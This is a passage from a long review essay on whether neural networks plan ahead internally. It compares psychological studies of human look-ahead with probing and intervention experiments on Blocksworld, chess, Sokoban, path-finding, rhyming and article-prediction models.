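Men and colleagues tested their idea on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a model rearranges stacks of coloured blocks one block at a time. In one example, white sits on gray, gray on red, and red on blue, while black and green stand alone. The goal is to have gray on black and red on blue, with white and green on their own. The solution is to pick up white, put it on the table, pick up gray, and stack it on black.

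A greedy model filling in the first step would represent only "white". A model that looks ahead might also represent "gray", which it will need two steps later. The hypothesis is that a probe can detect some of a model's later decisions in its activations while it predicts its next action. Men and colleagues limit this hypothesis to the near future, puzzles where nothing is hidden, and cases where the model plans successfully.

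These restrictions make the hypothesis easier to satisfy. It predicts that a probe will succeed "to some extent", so a score slightly above guessing could count in its favour. Men and colleagues also analysed only puzzles that the models had solved, so their results can't show whether these representations distinguish successful planning from failure.

More importantly, the hypothesis is about whether the information exists, not whether the model uses it to choose the present step. Hanna and Ameisen similarly complain that most earlier work on internal planning looks for evidence of a goal, not of reasoning towards it. In Blocksworld, the prompt states the goal, so without working out any sequence of moves, the model can infer from the words "gray on black" that gray will probably have to move. A probe that finds "gray" at the first step may have found only the goal.

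The human experiments suggest the stronger hypothesis that a model's representation of a later step changes what it does first. When people accept a loss now to reach a larger gain later, the later gain has affected their present choice, whether through look-ahead or a cached value.

### People as a source of ideas

Men and colleagues say that psychology inspired their hypothesis. Using human evidence as a source of ideas requires the fewest assumptions, because an idea can be worth testing even if people and models have little in common. This use of the evidence fails only if it sends researchers in an unhelpful direction.

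Researchers may not need psychology to ask the general question of whether a model considers anything beyond its next step. Computer scientists have distinguished greedy programs from programs that search since the early days of their field, and Men and colleagues mention earlier studies that had found future tokens in models' activations. Human evidence is more useful when it is specific. For example, the finding that people stop exploring a route after a large loss gives researchers a pattern to look for and a task that reveals it.

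In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row and adapted the search program that van Opheusden and colleagues had fitted to human play. They used it to test whether the later moves a model wrote about in its reasoning helped to predict the move it chose. Without the human research, they would have had to invent both the program and a standard of comparison.

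Researchers risk looking only for what they have already seen in people. A model processes every position in its prompt at the same time, so it might prepare pieces of many possible continuations at once. Researchers looking for one sequence of imagined steps, like the slow signal in the brain recordings, could miss this.

### Tasks that reward preparation

Another reason to expect look-ahead in models doesn't depend on whether people look ahead. If a task is hard to do well without representing later steps, training on it should push any system that can represent those steps to do so. People and models could develop similar abilities because they face similar problems.

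Wu and colleagues show how ordinary training can create this pressure. During training, a model reads a text and tries to predict each next token. At every position it receives a loss, a number that is larger when it gave the correct token a lower probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of these losses. For a text with three positions:

total loss = L₁ + L₂ + L₃

Later positions can use activations from earlier ones, so what the model computes at position 1 can affect all three losses. Suppose an extra computation there raises L₁ by 0.1, because it uses capacity that would have helped with the immediate prediction, but lowers L₂ and L₃ by 0.2 each. The total loss falls by 0.3, so training favours the extra computation. A model trained only to predict the next token can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens.

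Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. They contrast it with breadcrumbs, where the information most useful for the present token is also useful later, so the model doesn't sacrifice performance on the present token to help with later ones. A probe could find information about later tokens in either case.

To see whether a network would pre-cache when it had a strong reason to, they designed an artificial task. The network receives a series of random numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each with a switch that is on or off. When the switch is off, the correct answer is just the current number. When it is on, the correct answer is

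sin(10 × previous number) + sin(10 × the one before that) + …

with ten terms in all. A small network can't easily compute ten of these sines at once. It does better if it computes one sine whenever a number arrives and stores it, although the current answer never depends on it.

Wu and colleagues could also make this preparation less likely to be useful. If the switch is on 1% of the time, the chance that none of the next ten positions will need a particular sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The networks learned to compute the sines in advance even then.

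This task shows that training can lead a network to prepare for later steps, but pre-caching isn't necessarily look-ahead. The network can do work that is often useful later without representing any possible later step, as a cook might chop onions before knowing what anyone will order.

Ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for choosing a word for its consequences. The training text is fixed, so if the model assigns a high probability to a different word that would have made the rest of the sentence easier to predict, the text doesn't change and the loss at that position goes up. Many current models later go through reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers and so can reward a word for what it leads to. But the door game and the two-step task show that a system can learn from such rewards by caching values, without representing the later steps when it chooses.

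The argument from rewards is therefore strongest for tasks where stored values and other shortcuts don't work, such as puzzles the system has never seen. Wu and colleagues built a task with few good alternatives to preparation, but natural language offers many more.

### Learning from writers who planned

People wrote much of the text that models learn from, and they often chose earlier words to suit later ones. A model that learns to predict their words might have to learn something about their plans. This argument is a reconstruction, since Men, Maar, Wu and their colleagues base their comparisons on other grounds.

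It adds something that the argument from rewards lacks. Although the training text is fixed, a present word in it may depend on a later word that the writer had in mind. Suppose that after "Someone who handles financial records is", 70% of writers continue with "an accountant" and 30% with "a bookkeeper". A model can predict the article by considering the possible nouns:

P(an) = P(accountant) × P(an | accountant) + P(bookkeeper) × P(an | bookkeeper)

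That gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A model that does this represents possible later words and uses them to predict the current one, even though nobody rewarded it for planning.

A model could also choose "an" in this familiar sentence because it had learned to associate the word with financial records, but it couldn't rely on such an association for an unusual occupation that rarely appears in the training text. If learning from planned text leads to look-ahead, the look-ahead should be clearest when the model has to combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way.

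However, a system can predict the results of planning without planning. The neural networks that Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained predicted people's four-in-a-row moves better than the search program did, although the networks had no built-in search. A language model may likewise learn to imitate planned text without planning.

The final text also doesn't show the order in which it was written. A novelist may write the ending first, or go back to chapter two and add a clue after finishing chapter twenty. Someone reading from the beginning sees more foresight than the writer had when she first drafted that passage. A model could benefit from representing events further ahead than the writer did, so we can't infer how far ahead a model plans from how far ahead people plan a spoken sentence.

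### Poor planners who can still plan a sentence

Maar and colleagues also respond to doubts that models can plan. They cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models had limited success at producing explicit plans, but argue that this doesn't rule out internal planning. They point out that people's general planning abilities are limited too, yet people plan ahead when they speak. Models might therefore manage a simpler kind of planning that relies on rules of thumb.

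If people can be poor planners in general and still prepare the end of a sentence, then a model's poor results on long puzzles don't rule out that it plans its rhymes. But this comparison gives no positive reason to think that it does, since a system might be bad at both.

The human evidence that Maar and colleagues cite doesn't fit their argument very well. To show that people's planning abilities are limited, they cite research on the planning fallacy, but someone can put every step in the right order and still underestimate how long the task will take. People's shallow search in unfamiliar games would have been a better example. As evidence of planning in speech, they cite Brown-Schmidt and Konopka, whose study is at least as much about what speakers leave until later. The comparison between people and models still holds if we use other studies, such as Ferreira and Swets's arithmetic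 experiments.

A speaker also has the advantage of usually starting with an idea to turn into a sentence. We can't assume a model does, and researchers need to find out whether it forms anything like this idea before it writes.

Maar and colleagues add that a model may not need much planning ability to write a rhyming line, because earlier poetry programs did reasonably well with fairly simple methods. This makes it more plausible that a model could plan a rhyme, but it also makes successful rhyming weaker evidence of planning, because a simpler method might have been enough.

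The older results on explicit planning may be weak evidence about current models. If newer models plan well in general, the possibility that they plan locally needs less defense. Good written plans would still not show what happens in the models' activations, though.

### A fixed number of layers per token

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a system spending a constant amount of time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues acknowledge that this objection also applies to internal planning. Hard problems can need far more computation than easy ones, but a model passes each token through the same number of layers whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation.

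People can take more time to think. The online chess players in Russek and colleagues' study thought longer about positions where calculation was more useful. A model can't pause before a token in the same way, a difference that Wu and colleagues also mention.

The objection is a convincing argument that a model can't search every decision tree completely before it writes a word. But people don't do that either. They prune branches, stop early and use stored values, and a model could do something similar within a fixed limit.

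Pre-caching also lets a model spread its work over several positions. In the sine task, the network computes one sine at each position and later adds up ten of them. This helps when the parts don't depend on one another. When each step depends on the previous step's result, preparation at earlier positions helps less, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If a model has 40 layers and each step of a calculation takes at least one, it can't work through 60 dependent steps before writing its next token. It would need to find a shortcut or write some intermediate results and continue from those.

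A model's fixed number of layers is a reason to expect a limit on its internal look-ahead, which may be short for difficult problems, but not a reason to expect no look-ahead at all. We also can't infer how much a model plans in its activations from its written reasoning, because each token it writes gives it another pass through all the layers.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

A model and a person may arrive at the same far-sighted choice differently. This problem already arises in studies of people, who can look far-sighted in the two-step task without simulating anything. A language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read, so it may have even more ways to look far-sighted without simulation.

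Chen and colleagues' study gives a reason not to assume that a model plans the way its writing suggests. The models often wrote about several future moves in four-in-a-row, much as a person thinking aloud might. But a program that ignored everything after the first move fitted their choices better than one that used the whole written search. In van Opheusden and colleagues' study, a program that looked further ahead fitted people's moves better than one that stopped at the first move.

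Researchers can test the mechanism directly by replacing a model's representation of one later step with another. If the model changes its first step to suit the replacement, the evidence for a resemblance to human planning is no longer only behavioural. The resemblance may still be limited, because a model could use a later step in its calculations without comparing several possible futures.

### Conscious thoughts and shallow plans

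Men and colleagues cite a paper by Baumeister and colleagues, but it covers a different kind of thinking from the one Men and colleagues look for. It discusses explicit thoughts about the future, and gives important roles to emotion, culture and the stories people tell about their lives. Its evidence does not show that a person choosing one action represents the action two steps later.

They do mention faster, less deliberate expectations, such as expecting a stair to be there when one puts a foot down without looking. But this is a passing example of prediction, in which the person isn't comparing different steps she could take.

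The objection weakens the citation more than it weakens the hypothesis. Men and colleagues could instead have cited the pruning experiment, in which people's choices depended on gains several moves away, or the recordings of people stepping through a loop of objects before deciding. They also tested models directly, so a poorly chosen human study doesn't make their measurements wrong.

Another difficulty is that better studies of people often find little look-ahead. People playing unfamiliar games seemed to look only one step ahead, and almost half of Hey and Knoll's participants didn't plan ahead at all. If it is reasonable to argue that models may look ahead because people do, it seems equally reasonable to argue that models may not because people often don't.

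A useful comparison has to include the conditions under which people look ahead. They seem to do it more when it increases their rewards, when they have enough time and, in four-in-a-row, when they have more experience. These conditions suggest testable predictions about models. For example, if a model represented later steps equally well whether or not they mattered to its choice, that would be evidence against the comparison and might mean that the probe was detecting something other than look-ahead.

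### Human models that came from AI

Some of the resemblance between people and AI systems comes from the tools researchers use to describe people. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the search programs used in psychology to artificial intelligence. The four-in-a-row program adapts a method called heuristic search. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a similar way for computers to play chess. Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation in 1993, also as a method for machines, and psychologists later tested it as an account of human choice.

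Researchers who study human thinking and researchers who build AI have borrowed from each other. Newell and Simon, for example, based some of their problem-solving programs on transcripts of people thinking aloud. So when a researcher describes human planning as a search through a decision tree and then finds something like a search in a machine, the two may match partly because people had already shaped that description to fit both.

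Shannon's chess player and the four-in-a-row program were designed to search, but nobody writes a search procedure into the transformer layers of a language model. So even though psychologists borrowed from older AI programs, people may not resemble a language model. If researchers use the same search program to interpret both, and compare only versions of tree search, one version will fit best even when neither the person nor the model is searching a tree.

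A borrowed program can still make wrong predictions, as when the four-in-a-row program failed to block threats that people usually blocked. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, similar programs led to different conclusions about people and models, so the shared method evidently didn't force the two to look alike. But it could still miss a strategy that none of the programs included.

### Predictions and the tests they need

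Most of the tests below need an intervention, because a probe may read information that the model doesn't use, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes. The first row extends the hypothesis of Men and colleagues by requiring that the model use the later step. The row on planning with gaps corresponds to what Maar and colleagues call backward planning. The other predictions are reconstructed from the human findings, and a model could fail any of them and still plan in a way people don't.

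| Finding about people | What it suggests about models | Test it requires |
|---|---|---|
| People can accept an early loss because of a gain several moves later | A model represents later steps while choosing the first, and uses them to choose it | Replace the represented later step with a different one and check whether the first step changes to suit it |
| People often stop exploring a route after a large loss, even when it leads to the best total | A model represents the steps after a large loss less clearly, or gives them less influence | Compare routes that are identical except for the size of the first loss, using both probes and interventions |
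| Estimated planning depth in four-in-a-row grows with practice | A model looks further ahead in a game after more training on it | Save the same network at several stages of training and intervene on steps at different distances, in positions it hasn't seen |
| People can make far-sighted choices from cached values or a successor representation | A model can choose well without simulating later steps | Change a later payoff or connection just before the choice, including for options it rarely takes, and check whether the first step changes at once |
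| Chess masters recall real positions far better than scrambled ones, which suggests that they recognise familiar patterns | A model relies on recognition in familiar positions and on look-ahead, if at all, in unfamiliar ones | Make the same intervention in common and rare positions that need equally deep search |
| Speakers seem to choose words further ahead than they prepare the sounds | A model represents the meaning of a later word before its exact spelling or sound | Probe for meaning and form separately at several distances, then intervene on each |
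| People can plan with gaps, settling a later part before the parts in between | A model represents the last word of a line before the words that lead to it | Change the represented last word before the line begins and check whether the middle of the line changes to fit |
| People tend to look less far ahead under time pressure | A model with fewer layers looks less far ahead when it can't write out its reasoning | Train networks that differ only in their number of layers and compare them on puzzles with known required depths |
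| Fast sequences in brain recordings can represent later states without predicting the choice | A probe can find later steps that a model doesn't use | Change the information that the probe reads and check whether the model's choice changes as well as the probe's output |

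## Tests in networks that choose moves and actions

Puzzles and board games make it easier to test a network for look-ahead, because researchers know which later steps it should represent. The block-stacking experiment by Men and colleagues was an early attempt with language models. They further trained two models from 2023, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on 567 puzzles. The prompt supplied the correct steps so far, and the model filled in the next answer rather than writing a whole plan. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, the two models got every step right 61% and 63% of the time.

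The researchers then took 400 of the correctly solved puzzles, trained probes on four-fifths of them and tested the probes on the rest. A probe using Llama-2's activations at the first step predicted the answer at the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51.

### What a guess would score

With six equally likely colours, a random guess would be right 17% of the time, or 14% if the table counts as a seventh possible answer. Men and colleagues report neither a guessing rate nor a control probe trained on random labels or on an untrained network.

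Even 17% is probably too low a baseline, because the prompt reveals part of the answer. The sixth step puts a block down, and the answer is whatever it lands on. In the example puzzle, the goal is gray on black and red on blue, so only black and blue have to support another block. Someone who assumed that the last step completes a stack could guess between those two and be right half the time without working out any moves. Other puzzles have different goals, so 50% isn't the exact baseline, but it is close enough to 51% to make the score weak evidence of look-ahead. The test set also had only 80 puzzles, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and 51% is the highest score among several probes.

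The probes predicted the sixth step better as the model got closer to it. Men and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to plan far ahead. But a probe that worked by elimination would improve in the same way, since each completed step leaves fewer blocks to move.

### Remembering the past or preparing for the future

The researchers also tried to show that the models use this information. They blocked the model's attention to the colours in all earlier steps, then restored one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the right answer by 0.24 at the sixth step, and restoring the third raised it by 0.46 at the fifth. They argue that earlier steps wouldn't help a greedy model with later ones, so the models must look ahead.

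A greedy model would also need the earlier steps, because the prompt lists the starting arrangement and the moves so far but not the current arrangement. Without the record that white moved to the table, a model can't infer that gray is now free to move, so it can't sensibly choose even its next step. The masking results show that the models use history, but they don't show whether future steps affect the current one.

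Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a stricter test. Researchers look for a feature in the activations that promotes a particular later token, then suppress it early on. If the model is planning for that token, the next token and at least one token in between should change, and the later token should disappear. Nainani and colleagues draw no conclusion when the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it there. Every colour in a Blocksworld puzzle appears in the prompt, so planning would be hard to detect there even with this test.

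### A chess network without its search program

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network, which chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still plays at a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. The network is a transformer but not a language model. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and processes them all together.

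The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't, so simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then gives checkmate with a rook on the third half-move.

A probe given the destination of the first move identified the destination of the third 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, the sort of baseline that the Blocksworld experiment lacked.

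To see whether the network uses this information, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each board, for example with one piece removed. They chose alterations that changed the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weak one. Then they copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into the network's processing of the original. They measured the effect in log odds:

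log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the right move. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the squares other than the two destinations and the altered square, even the most influential lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

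The researchers also traced part of the route this information takes. One attention component in the twelfth layer often carries information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Cutting that single link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In another test, they blocked information about what the piece could do after making the third move, which lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

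So a later move influences the network's present choice, at least in hard puzzles that it solves. It is less clear whether the network steps through the moves. It may have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as one pattern, as a chess master would, and disturbing either square would then stop the pattern from working. The test that blocked the piece's possible later moves is harder to explain this way, though a detailed enough pattern could include those moves too.

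### Other lines and longer lines

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 positions with two good first moves, where the network chose each about half the time. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. A player comparing the two lines would respond the same way.

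Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak. When people thought aloud, their deepest lines averaged about six to nine half-moves, but these depths aren't comparable with the probe results, because a person who reports a line of nine half-moves has named every move in it, while a probe can beat its baseline by occasionally identifying one square.

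The opponent's replies seem to matter surprisingly little. Probes could read the replies, but disturbing the squares the opponent moved to had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this is because the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious. The network may also handle replies in a way that changing one square at a time doesn't reveal. Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching as an explanation for the results as a whole.

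### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can look ahead successfully and still choose badly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output was a different move. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

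The network's look-ahead seemed to work even in the puzzles it got wrong. Probes could find the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the link in the twelfth layer again made the right move less likely. When the researchers shifted the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution, which is probably part of the explanation. But in a more general set of puzzles, the same shift also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found. It also makes the network play more boldly, which tends to help in chess puzzles.

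The network's mistakes are like the ones people in the pruning experiment would make if they saw the gain after a large loss but gave it too little weight. They also show why a wrong move is poor evidence that a network or a person failed to look ahead.

### Redirecting an agent in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Computer scientists call this kind of network model-free because its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. Psychologists use the same word for choices based on cached values, but a network that is model-free in the computer science sense may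 still learn to look ahead.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these far better from the agent's activations than from the board alone. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, which looked like a plan for the level.

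Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a longer one, and it normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the activations for squares at the start of the long route.

| What the researchers redirected | Levels solved by the longer route | With random patterns instead |
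|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

(The ranges cover interventions at three different layers.)

Random damage would be unlikely to make the agent solve the level by the exact route the researchers chose. But the researchers added the "never" pattern at every step and also marked the first step of the longer route, so they may partly have been steering individual moves. In the examples they show, though, the probes detect a new plan along the entire longer route.

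The agent's plans also improved when it had more time before acting. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its future moves steadily more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time around when its representations of future moves became clear. People playing four-in-a-row also seem to search further when they have longer to think. The Sokoban agent can use extra time because it feeds its activations back into itself, which an ordinary language model can't do between tokens.

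The agent seems to build its plans in a less human way. It appears to extend several paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. People in the spider task mostly worked forward unless they had a good reason to start from the end. The evidence for the agent's method comes mainly from examples of plans taking shape, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans affect its moves.

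### Paths through a network of numbers

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied small language models that they had trained to find paths. The prompt lists pairs of connected nodes in random order, and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The researchers wanted to avoid probes, since a probe may learn to work out an answer that the model hasn't. They trained another network to compress the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the activations behind each token of the answer. Then they measured the mutual information between the codes:

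I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Mutual information is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 1 bit if each code has two equally common values and the codes always match, and 0 if the codes are unrelated.

The planning horizon measured this way depended on the task. When models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information in the prompt's activations about later tokens fell to about a fifth by the tenth token after the first. In path-finding, it stayed high. When a path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the activations held more information about the second of these than about the first, even though the model had to write the first one sooner.

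To see why that might happen, suppose the start connects to nodes 11, 17 and 23, and the goal connects to nodes 8 and 13. Node 11 leads to 8, 17 leads to 13, and 23 leads to a dead end. A model that works forward has to rule out 23, while one that works backward can begin with either 8 or 13. The researchers note that a person might also solve the task backward. But finding a node next to the goal takes only one lookup, so the extra information about that node doesn't show that the model used it to choose the first node.

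To find out whether the models also consider alternatives, the researchers gave each puzzle two correct paths and one decoy. When the ordinary models solved a puzzle, their activations held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path they didn't write as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8. The information about the unused path could be left over from comparing the two correct paths, or from looking up everything connected to the goal. Mutual information can't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers didn't change the information about the unused path to see whether the model's choice changed.

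### Training a model to look ahead

Other researchers have tried to build look-ahead into a model. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model run several extra steps before it writes a token. At each extra step, the model feeds its last activations back in as input instead of choosing a word. They train the first extra step to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The model then writes only the next token.

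Later hidden steps can also revise earlier ones. In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3, while another cell in the same row allows only 3. Once the model has represented that later 3, it can choose 1 for the first cell.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Extra blank tokens before the answer | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
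| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which node a path leads to | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The blank tokens are a useful comparison because they give a model more room to compute without requiring it to predict anything further ahead. Look-ahead helped more than blank tokens did, most clearly in the larger Sudoku. The maze result is much weaker. Of about 200 test mazes, the new method solved roughly 43 and ordinary training solved roughly 37.

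Extra layers didn't explain the gain. The look-ahead model had only two, while a 32-layer model with ordinary training scored 80% on the small Sudoku. The look-ahead model's accuracy also dropped when the researchers stopped later hidden steps from influencing earlier ones, so it seemed to use later cells to choose the current one.

These were tiny models trained from scratch on a single kind of puzzle. When Noci and colleagues tried the method on two existing language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and about the same as with ordinary training. The existing models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead this way. The method shows that look-ahead can help a transformer, but it isn't evidence that models develop look-ahead without training that encourages it.

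### When the plan is in the text

Many current models can plan without doing all of the look-ahead in their activations, because they write out their reasoning first. In the door game, a model might write that the left door leads to a total of at most 8 and that the right door leads to 10. Those totals are then part of its input, so it could choose a door by comparing them, without representing the second pair of doors at that point.

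A researcher who studied only the activations behind the final answer might find no look-ahead and conclude that the model was greedy, even though the look-ahead happened several sentences earlier in its written reasoning. A measure of planning depth for such a model therefore has to cover both the written steps and whatever the model represents internally while writing each one.

A model's written reasoning is part of its computation, since each new token gives it another pass through its layers. The text also stays available, so the model has less need to hold earlier results in its activations. Written reasoning resembles a chess player thinking aloud, but the player can think without talking. A better human comparison might be someone working with pencil and paper, or the people in the spider task, whose uncovered payoffs stayed on the screen.

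Noci and colleagues point out that reasoning in writing also has a drawback, because the model has to commit to a particular word at each step, whereas hidden steps can keep several possibilities open. A mistake in the text can leave the model stuck, although some models go back and correct themselves. Bush and colleagues compare how the Sokoban agent revises its plans with how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely through reinforcement learning, corrects itself in its written reasoning.

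A written plan may also have little effect on the choice, as the four-in-a-row study by Chen, Li and colleagues suggests. Researchers can test this more directly with a model than with a person. They can change one line of the reasoning, such as the total behind the right door, and let the model continue. If it still picks the same door, that line probably didn't determine its choice.

### Giving people and models the same task

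Four-in-a-row allows the most direct comparison between people and language models, because researchers have used similar search programs to interpret both. Practised players seemed to look four to six moves ahead and the models only one. But people playing unfamiliar board games for the first time also seemed to look only one move ahead, so the models may resemble beginners rather than differ from people in general.

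Comparisons between people and models should include how often each overlooks patterns on the board, as well as how deeply each searches. The human studies estimated both, and a model that searches deeply could still choose badly because it missed a pattern. To compare how people and models adapt, researchers would need to vary something similar for both. They could vary the time people have for each move. The nearest equivalent for a model might be a limit on how much reasoning it can write, although a second of thought and a written sentence aren't interchangeable.

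None of these experiments shows how a leading model of 2026 plans internally. The largest networks whose activations researchers examined were the two 7-billion-parameter models that stacked blocks, and the clearest evidence of look-ahead comes from networks that play only chess or Sokoban. Men and colleagues note that outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, so comparing them with people has to rely on the models' choices and written text.

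The gem-collecting puzzles from the study of adaptive planning depth would suit a comparison between people and a model, since each puzzle requires a known depth of planning and researchers can generate new ones that no model has seen. Giving both the same puzzles, once when they are allowed to write notes and once when they are not, would show at what depth each begins to fail and how much writing helps.

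## Tests in language models that write text

Ordinary text is harder to study than a puzzle or a board game because most sentences could continue in many ways. Researchers have addressed this by changing how a model learns, or by choosing sentences in which a later word limits the earlier ones.

### Removing the reward for preparation

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tried to separate pre-caching, which makes the prediction at the present token somewhat worse, from breadcrumbs, which don't. Probing can't distinguish the two, so the researchers compared two kinds of training.

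Ordinary training can reward work at one position for reducing errors at later ones. In what they call myopic training, each position's computation changes only to reduce the error at that position. Later positions can still read the earlier activations, so a myopic model can use breadcrumbs but has no reason to pre-cache. The difference in loss shows how much pre-caching helps:

myopia gap = loss after myopic training − loss after ordinary training

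In the artificial task, when 30% of positions needed the sum of sines, the loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. A network that always answered zero would have had a loss of 1.26.

In natural text the gap was small. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in three ways:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Without access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

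The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from earlier text. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but then fell behind. Most of what GPT-2 carries forward seems to be information it computed to predict the current token that also happens to help with later ones.

The researchers repeated the comparison with eight models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. But the researchers started from models that had already been through ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what those models had learned. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation over a longer distance.

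The myopia gap measures how much preparation helps but not what the model prepares. A model could compute useful information about grammar in advance without representing any particular later word.

### Changing a rhyme before the line begins

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for particular words that would come later in its text. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".

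To find out what the model represented at the end of that line, they trained a second network to describe its activations as a long list of features. Most features are zero for any given text, and each tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Maar and colleagues describe what happened when Lindsey's team changed them:

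| Change at the line break | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Add "green" | Ends with "green" instead of a rhyme |

Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end of the line, it would have written "His hunger was like a starving" with or without the suppression.

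This is some of the best evidence of internal planning in a language model, but the "rabbit" feature may also have worked as a topic. It could have made the model more likely to write "starving" because hungry animals are associated with carrots, without the model preparing a place for the final word. Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, so outside researchers can't replicate it.

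Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to a much smaller open model, Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To pass their test for planning, suppressing a feature for a later word must also change the words leading up to it. No feature passed. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, a pattern the researchers call improvisation.

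The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second value, which Python code refers to as item 1. Much earlier in the line, when the model was about to write a comma, a feature promoting "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote "1", so its code failed the task.

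Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 had no clear answer. They caution that some features passed the test even though only one of the ten tokens each feature promoted most strongly was related to the task. Suppressing such a feature could disrupt the code for reasons unrelated to planning.

They also tested an earlier version of the model, from before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, features were active for two incompatible formulas. Suppressing a feature for the minus sign in the wrong formula made the model write the correct one. So the earlier version could already plan to some extent, but sometimes towards the wrong target.

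### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Articles are a cleaner test than rhymes because "an" has no connection to the topic of accounting. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on the sentence about someone who handles financial records and on similar ones.

All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote "a" even when the answer required "an". Performance improved with size in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

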